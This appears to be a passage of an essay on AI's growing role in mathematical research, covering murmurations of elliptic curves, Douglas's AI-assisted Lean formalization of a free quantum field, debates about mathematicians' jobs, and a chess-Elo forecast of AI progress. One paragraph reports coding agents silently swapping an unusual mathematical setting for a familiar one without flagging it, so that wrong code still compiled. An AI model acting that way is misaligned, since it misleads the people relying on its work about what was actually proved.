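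His main example comes from elliptic curves, which are equations such as y² = x³ − x. For each prime p, one can count the solutions when x and y are whole numbers modulo p. For most primes, the number a_p is p minus this count. For instance, y² = x³ − x has seven solutions modulo 5, so a₅ = 5 − 7 = −2.

For a single curve, these numbers jump around with no obvious pattern as p grows. In 2022 Yang-Hui He, Lee and colleagues averaged them over many curves at once:

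f_r(n) = the average of a_p(E) over all curves E of rank r with conductor between N₁ and N₂, where p is the nth prime.

The conductor is a whole number that roughly measures a curve's complexity, and the rank measures how plentiful its rational solutions are. When the researchers plotted the average against n, it rose and fell in waves, now known as murmurations, which differed between rank 0 and rank 1. Nobody had expected them, although computing the average requires only a large database and the idea of averaging over curves, not machine learning.

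Lee and another group later used machine learning to fill a gap in such a database. It held about 35,000 Maass forms, which are highly symmetric wave-like functions. The Fricke sign, a plus or minus that describes how a form behaves under one symmetry, was missing for about half of them. A simple statistical classifier predicted the sign with 96.12 percent accuracy, compared with 95.45 percent for an existing heuristic. An error rate of 4 percent would ruin a proof after about 25 steps, but it has little effect on an average over thousands of forms. Assistants can therefore be useful for suggesting conjectures long before anyone can trust them with proofs.

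People still have to work out what a pattern means. FunSearch, which works much like AlphaEvolve, produced a program that constructs a record-breaking "cap set" in eight dimensions. The set has 512 points, with coordinates 0, 1 or 2, and no three different points in it add up to zero modulo 3. FunSearch's developers then studied the program and found a simpler description of the same set.

### Douglas formalizes a quantum field

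Douglas tested AI assistants on his own subject between July 2025 and March 2026. With Sarah Hoback, Anna Mei and Ron Nissim, he used them to formalize in Lean the simplest quantum field theory, which describes one kind of particle, with mass but no interactions, in four dimensions. Physicists define the theory by summing over every possible shape of the field, but the usual formula multiplies infinitely many factors and has no literal meaning. The team had to construct a legitimate probability distribution over fields and prove that it satisfies the five Glimm–Jaffe axioms, which connect it to ordinary quantum theory.

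The mathematics was already in textbooks, and Douglas and colleagues wanted to know whether formalizing it had become practical. They began by asking GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 to translate an informal outline into Lean. The code was poor, though it suggested definitions and theorems they would need. So they wrote the basic definitions and the axioms by hand and used AI coding agents for most of the proofs.

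They mostly worked backward from the goal. When an agent got stuck, they asked it to propose a simpler helper lemma that would complete the proof if it were true. They provisionally accepted the lemma and listed it to prove later. Because a false lemma would have wasted the work that depended on it, they tested candidates on numerical examples and had other models review them. Asking for lemmas general enough to appear in a textbook led to fewer false ones. The first version assumed three known theorems without proof, but later versions removed all three assumptions.

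The human members of the team made the worst mistake. As physicists always do, they had defined the field's covariance, which describes how its values at two points are related, as the Fourier transform of 1/(p² + m²). In four dimensions this integral doesn't converge absolutely, so its value depends on how one adds up the pieces, and in some contexts it could count as zero. Lean would have accepted proofs about the wrong object. Nissim, a mathematician, noticed the problem soon after he joined, and the team switched to a formula that converges absolutely.

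The agents made subtler mistakes of the same kind. They would replace an unusual setting with a more familiar one without flagging the change, for instance by applying facts about ordinary complex matrices to matrices whose entries follow different rules. The code often still compiled. Asking a model to translate the Lean code back into English didn't reliably reveal such errors, but using a new definition to prove one extra fact usually did. Agents also spent hours adding lemmas without making progress, until a person suggested a better approach.

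Douglas and colleagues concluded that people were most useful for getting definitions right, planning the proof and supplying an outline in ordinary mathematical language. They expected some of AI's limits in these areas to be short-lived. In February 2026 Claude Code proved Bochner's theorem, one of the results they needed, in two days and almost on its own.

AI's trouble with definitions has lasted longer. In October 2026 Krippendorf and colleagues still found AI weaker at choosing definitions and designing libraries than at writing proofs. Choosing definitions is harder in physics, because a checked proof doesn't show that its definitions describe the intended physical system.

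### Will there be work for people?

While working on the project, Douglas and colleagues came to expect that the bottleneck in research would soon be reading papers, not writing them. In the April 2026 essay, Barkeshli and colleagues extend this idea to AI systems arbitrarily more powerful than people. They think people would keep doing mathematics, which would probably flourish and be more popular and accessible than ever. Machines would speed up the work and suggest new directions, but progress would depend on how much human minds could absorb, since mathematicians will always want to understand. They also warn that relying on AI for the details may weaken that understanding, much as relying on GPS may have weakened our sense of direction.

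Barkeshli and colleagues also argue that people will never run out of mathematics to explore. They reason that any machine has limited computing power, and that possible mathematics grows too fast for machines to explore every direction.

That is true, but it doesn't show that the untouched directions are worth exploring. Almost all provable statements are uninteresting, so the argument would hold even if machines had already explored everything interesting. Machines with good judgment would also explore the most promising directions first. Worthwhile mathematics would be left for people only if they were interested in different problems from the ones machines explored, or if machine time remained scarce. Both are possible, but the size of mathematics doesn't guarantee either.

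The argument is even weaker as a defense of paid posts. Tao (2026) reports in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that in the second round of First Proof, a test on ten unpublished research problems, experts accepted at least one AI solution to seven of them. The computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. A funder who only wants the answer has little reason to pay a mathematician's salary for a month. People may still have a comparative advantage in something as long as machine time is limited, as an economist might reply, but that doesn't guarantee them a living wage.

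*A Letter From 2029*, by the mathematician Brett Wick of Washington University in St. Louis, responds directly to the idea that there will always be work. Wick imagines writing to his 2026 self, so the events are fictional, but the fears are his own. The letter's narrator once said confidently that mathematics is infinite. Three years later, he is more concerned with whether the remaining problems will require what he has spent his career learning. He can't tell his graduate students what their careers will look like.

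Wick also doubts that intuition will protect anyone. His narrator found that he had confused skills he couldn't explain with skills that are hard for a machine to learn. Claude's part in the Riemann proof somewhat supports Wick's doubt.

Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist at UCLA, is more hopeful about what work will be left for people. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI will soon handle a reasonable share of research-level mathematics, and asks what mathematicians want from a solved problem. Finding a proof is only the first of five stages. Someone must also verify it and explain it clearly, other mathematicians must absorb and accept it, and it should eventually become part of the standard theory in textbooks. According to The Stanford Daily, he used the term "proof digestion" at Stanford in spring 2026 for streamlining a proof, explaining it to others and connecting it to past and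 future work.

AI speeds up the first two stages the most, so Tao expects proofs to pile up at the later ones. The Erdős problems website already has dozens of AI-generated submissions, many of which no expert has volunteered to vouch for. Better AI writing will help, but it can also make a proof too smooth. The awkward passages in a human paper often show where the author struggled and where the reader should slow down. Wick has a similar worry about research itself, and advises mathematicians to be careful about using AI to shorten the time they spend stuck on a new problem.

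Tao's rule of thumb is that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He considers a proof incomplete if nobody can properly explain it, even when a computer has verified it. By that standard, the Riemann proof still needs a lot of work, although Alpöge can explain its strategy.

Tao and Wick differ mainly on whether machines will also take over digestion, the last stage, in which a result is worked into the standard theory. Tao thinks this is the stage AI can speed up least. The experience of Douglas and his colleagues supports him so far, because their agents' summaries focused on trivial details and often left out the key ideas. But the team was using agents from early 2026 and saw no reason why the weakness should be permanent. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the Stanford symposium that people can't outsource understanding. He may be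 right, but students who have to do the understanding themselves could still learn from a machine.

According to *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the fear of replacement comes from mistaking theorem proving for the main purpose of mathematics. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Niels Henrik Abel's original proof, for example, while Évariste Galois's concepts transformed algebra. That is a good account of what lasts in mathematics, but as Tao points out, hiring, promotion and prizes all assume that proofs are scarce. Refereeing is voluntary, mostly uncredited and less prestigious than proving theorems. If understanding does become the bottleneck, mathematicians will have plenty to do, but much of it will be work that universities now barely reward.

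## Douglas's timetable and the comparison with computer chess

Over the years, Douglas has moved his predicted dates for AI's effects on mathematical research earlier. In February 2020 he told an audience at MIT that it was "premature to think that we're going to solve math in 10 years." He argued that a single step of mathematical reasoning is no simpler than a step of reasoning about anything else, and that computers still couldn't reliably answer general questions about plane tickets.

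Douglas expected mathematics to benefit early once general reasoning arrived. A lawyer who can see three steps ahead in a case is doing very well, but mathematicians regularly read books whose arguments run to tens of thousands of steps. A machine's ability to chain correct steps together is therefore much more useful in mathematics than in law.

Douglas expected a breakthrough in general reasoning to take ten years, a pace he modeled on the progress of Go programs. These began to improve quickly around 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a position by playing it out many times with random moves and counting the wins. He noted at CERN in 2021 that this method had produced significant gains by 2009 and led to AlphaGo in 2016.

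The Go analogy gives a duration but no starting date. If the breakthrough was the first reasoning models of late 2024, the full effect would come around 2034. Some people already expected faster progress. Douglas told the MIT audience about a manifesto in which a Google researcher argued that computers would prove or invent major results on their own by 2030. He called it very interesting but made a more cautious prediction.

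By March 2025, Douglas had put dates on his predictions. Leaders of AI companies were predicting artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, within two or three years. Douglas found this hard to believe but thought people should prepare for it. He thought good mathematical assistants were "very possible" by 2026 or 2027. If they came, he expected AI with strong research abilities five years later, in 2031 or 2032, and AI that matched the greatest mathematicians of all time five years after that, in 2036 or 2037, though he called this "hard to believe" too.

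### The chess calculation

The five-year intervals come from chess. If one player's Elo rating is d points higher than another's, the standard formula for the stronger player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A rating lead of d points means odds of 10^(d/400) to 1. A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1, or an expected score of 10/11, about 91 percent. Douglas's slide has 95 percent, which would take a lead of about 510 points. The error doesn't affect his dates, because he calculated them from rating points.

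The Swedish Chess Computer Association has rated chess programs since the 1980s, and found that they gained about 54 points a year on ordinary computers. At that rate, programs gain 400 points in about 7.4 years, so a new program should score about ten times as many points as a rival from seven years earlier. In 1992, programs could compete with masters, who are rated about 2200. The best human players are rated about 2800, 600 points higher, and at 54 points a year programs would have reached that level 11 years later, in 2003. Ordinary computers were reliably beating grandmasters by 2004.

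To apply this to mathematics, Douglas took a 2015 list of human players and supposed that AI would move up one 100-point band every two years. He tentatively suggested that a candidate master might correspond to a PhD student. The last column below shows what follows if AI reaches that level in 2026.

| Rating | Players in 2015 | Usual title | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2200–2299 | 5,323 | Candidate master | 2026 |
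| 2300–2399 | 2,869 | FIDE master | 2028 |
| 2400–2499 | 1,420 | International master | 2030 |
| 2500–2599 | 542 | Mostly grandmasters | 2032 |
| 2600–2699 | 187 | Grandmaster | 2034 |
| 2700–2799 | 40 | Grandmaster | 2036 |
| 2800 and above | 4 | Grandmaster | 2038 |

Douglas's "strong" research ability thus corresponds roughly to that of an ordinary grandmaster. His date for the greatest mathematicians corresponds to a place near the top of the list, give or take a year or two.

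Chess also shows how much difference special hardware can make. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, seven years before ordinary computers were reliably at that level. Ordinary computers improved by 54 points a year, so Deep Blue's enormous computing power gave it an advantage of something like 380 points.

### An index of AI progress

The chess figures are useful here only if AI in general improves at a similar rate. Single benchmarks are a poor guide to that rate over long periods, because models eventually get nearly everything right. So in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) combined 8,858 pairs of tasks and datasets into an index, much as the Dow Jones combines share prices. The tasks include Atari games, translation from English to German and the analysis of medical images.

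The index rises whenever someone beats a record. Suppose that on one day a model raises the best accuracy on one benchmark from 80 to 84 percent, a gain of 5 percent, and another model cuts the lowest error on a second benchmark from 10 to 9, a gain of 10 percent. Benchmarks with more results count for more. If the first has 30 results so far and the second has 10, the average gain is

(30 × 5% + 10 × 10%) / 40 = 6.25%.

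Douglas and Verstyuk multiply this by the number of records broken that day and divide by the number of benchmarks added over the past year. With two records and 500 new benchmarks, the index rises by 0.025 percent. These daily gains compound, and the published index is the logarithm of the total.

They found that AI benchmark measures like this one double about every 2.5 to 3 years, or grow tenfold in about 8 to 10 years. For chess, the odds grow tenfold in 7.4 years. Douglas described the two slopes as roughly the same.

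To put benchmark scores and chess ratings on one scale, Douglas treated a rise from 50 to 95 percent as equal to 400 Elo points. This is wrong for chess but makes some sense for benchmarks. A model that goes from 50 to 95 percent correct cuts its error rate by a factor of ten, from 50 percent to 5, and a gain of 400 Elo points multiplies the odds by ten.

However, the index doesn't treat all benchmarks this way. Before any weighting, a fall in the error rate from 50 to 5 percent in many small steps multiplies the index by nearly 10. The same improvement reported as a rise in accuracy from 50 to 95 percent multiplies it by only 1.9. The slope therefore depends partly on which score researchers report, and the close match with chess may be partly luck.

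### Computing power and human labor

Douglas and Verstyuk also wanted to know what drives the progress. They used a Cobb–Douglas production function, a standard model in economics (named after a different Douglas):

Y = A · K^0.2 · L^0.8.

Here Y is research output, K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of people working in relevant occupations, and A is a productivity factor. The exponents come from US industry accounts, where pay makes up about 80 percent of the value that research and development firms add. Because the exponents weren't chosen to match the AI data, the model's reasonable fit over five decades is more impressive.

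With these exponents, doubling the computing power raises output by 15 percent, while doubling the workforce raises it by 74 percent. Computing power doubled about every two years, so that growth alone would double output in ten years. The number of AI papers and patents did double about every ten years.

Benchmarks improved much faster than that. Douglas and Verstyuk think the likely reason is that AI took a growing share of the world's computing power, a shift that their estimate of K leaves out. The chipmaker Nvidia's revenue, for example, rose from the equivalent of 3 percent of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022. Other researchers found that the computing power used to train leading models doubled every six months over the same period. If K grew that fast, output in the model would double every 2.5 years, close to what the benchmarks show. This explanation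 is plausible, but it was made after the fact.

The large exponent on labor matters for the timetable. Up to now, L has counted people, whose numbers grow slowly. Once AI systems do much of the research, L can grow as fast as AI does, and the old slope is no longer a reliable basis for prediction. Douglas and Verstyuk left the effect of AI on AI research for future work, and the chess timetable also omits it.

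### Weaknesses of the analogy

To predict a date, even with a perfect measurement of the slope, Douglas needed to know where AI started and how far it had to go. He based both on his guess about PhD students. The final date would be almost four years later if a PhD student is more like a player rated 2000, and eleven years later if the distance from a PhD student to the greatest mathematicians is twice the distance from 2200 to 2800.

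It isn't clear that research ability can be measured on a single scale. Every chess game has a result that both players accept, and a single rating predicts results fairly well. In The Washington Post (2026), the Harvard mathematician Lauren Williams objected to the idea that mathematicians just pull conjectures out of a box and try to prove them. A rating might work for proving a given set of conjectures. But mathematicians also decide which conjectures to pose, and an AI system could be excellent at proving conjectures but poor at choosing them.

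Benchmarks such as Atari scores and translation quality have the same problem. They may show how fast the whole field is moving, but nobody has shown that a given rise in these scores produces a given rise in research ability.

The analogy is weakest for autonomous discovery. Chess programs were already playing at master level when Douglas's comparison begins. He put AI's ability to discover mathematics at "near-zero" in 2025, yet suggested it could be significant, or even superhuman, by 2035. Steady growth like that in chess can't justify this forecast, since there is no starting level to extrapolate from. Douglas acknowledged the difference and argued instead that language models had already made sudden leaps in unusual creative tasks, such as writing poems about the infinitude of the primes. Those leaps make a jump in discovery plausible, but they don't show when it would happen.

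### Chips, data and energy

Douglas named three things that could slow progress: the end of Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), a shortage of training data, and the large amounts of energy AI needs. He thought all three would matter someday, but not in the next few years.

In 2020, Douglas told the MIT audience that Moore's law in the strict sense had already run out and that companies were making up for it by buying more computers. He said Google had increased its computing power for research by a factor of 100,000 in six years, or a doubling about every four months. Douglas and Verstyuk pointed out that this can't continue forever, because AI's share of all computing can't exceed 100 percent. Starting from 18 percent, that share can double only about two and a half times. After that, growth has to come from cheaper chips or more spending overall.

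Douglas seems to have been right for the period he had in mind. If any of the three limits slowed AI in 2025 and 2026, the effect isn't visible in mathematics.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Four months after Douglas set out his timetable, AI models from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. According to Newser's *Teens Outsmart AI at Math Olympiad—but Not by Much* (2025), both models scored 35 points out of 42, a score matched by about a tenth of the 630 contestants. OpenAI's model worked under the same time limit as the students, without internet or tools. The company said it used only general-purpose techniques, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. That supports Douglas's view in 2020 that success in mathematics would come through general reasoning.

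Olympiad results are weak evidence of research ability, though. A professor writing in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* failed to make the US team as a student but still got tenure.

The unpublished research problems of First Proof were a better test. When the first round launched, the Harvard Mathematics Department's *When you do the math, humans still rule* described AI as largely unable to match top experts at the conceptual frontiers of mathematics. According to Barkeshli and colleagues, AI systems solved most of the problems on their own within a week of their release. The problems were intermediate results, perhaps the sort a supervisor would give a good PhD student, so AI in early 2026 was still roughly on Douglas's timetable.

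Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in May an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős had guessed that the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane grows only slightly faster than n. In September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize, and more than 100 other long-standing problems. The pace surprised the company's own mathematicians, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026).

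The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, with a person supplying the overall strategy.

Judging by the problems it has solved, AI reached strong research ability about five years ahead of Douglas's date. Taken literally, going from candidate master in March 2025 to a rating of 2700 in November 2026 would mean gaining about 450 points in 20 months, five times the rate in computer chess. Some of this acceleration is probably real, but some may come from rating several abilities on a single scale, since AI has improved much more at solving problems than at choosing them.

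### Later forecasts

Douglas doesn't appear to have published new dates since March 2025. He repeated the chess comparison in London that May, and in a talk at the Collège de France he again said he expected assistants and discovery systems to become truly useful within a few years. In April 2026 he, Barkeshli and Freedman wrote that they believed AI would discover mathematics "very soon". That sounds more confident than his remarks in 2025 but is too vague to count as a revised timetable.

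Other people's assessments went out of date quickly too. *AI in mathematics 2026* (2026) describes a June talk on the subject that its author had to update substantially by August. According to the paper, mathematicians had been saying seven weeks earlier that AI could carry out work but not decide its direction.

In March 2025, Douglas cited forecasts by company leaders that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2027 or 2028. He thought good mathematical assistants would be enough to fulfill that forecast, but he allowed ten more years for AI to match the greatest mathematicians.

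The ten-year estimate is based on AI improving at its old pace, which is doubtful once AI does part of the research on AI. The speed of mathematical progress in 2026 fits acceleration better than a steady gain of 54 points a year, but we can't infer from it how soon AI will learn to choose good problems.
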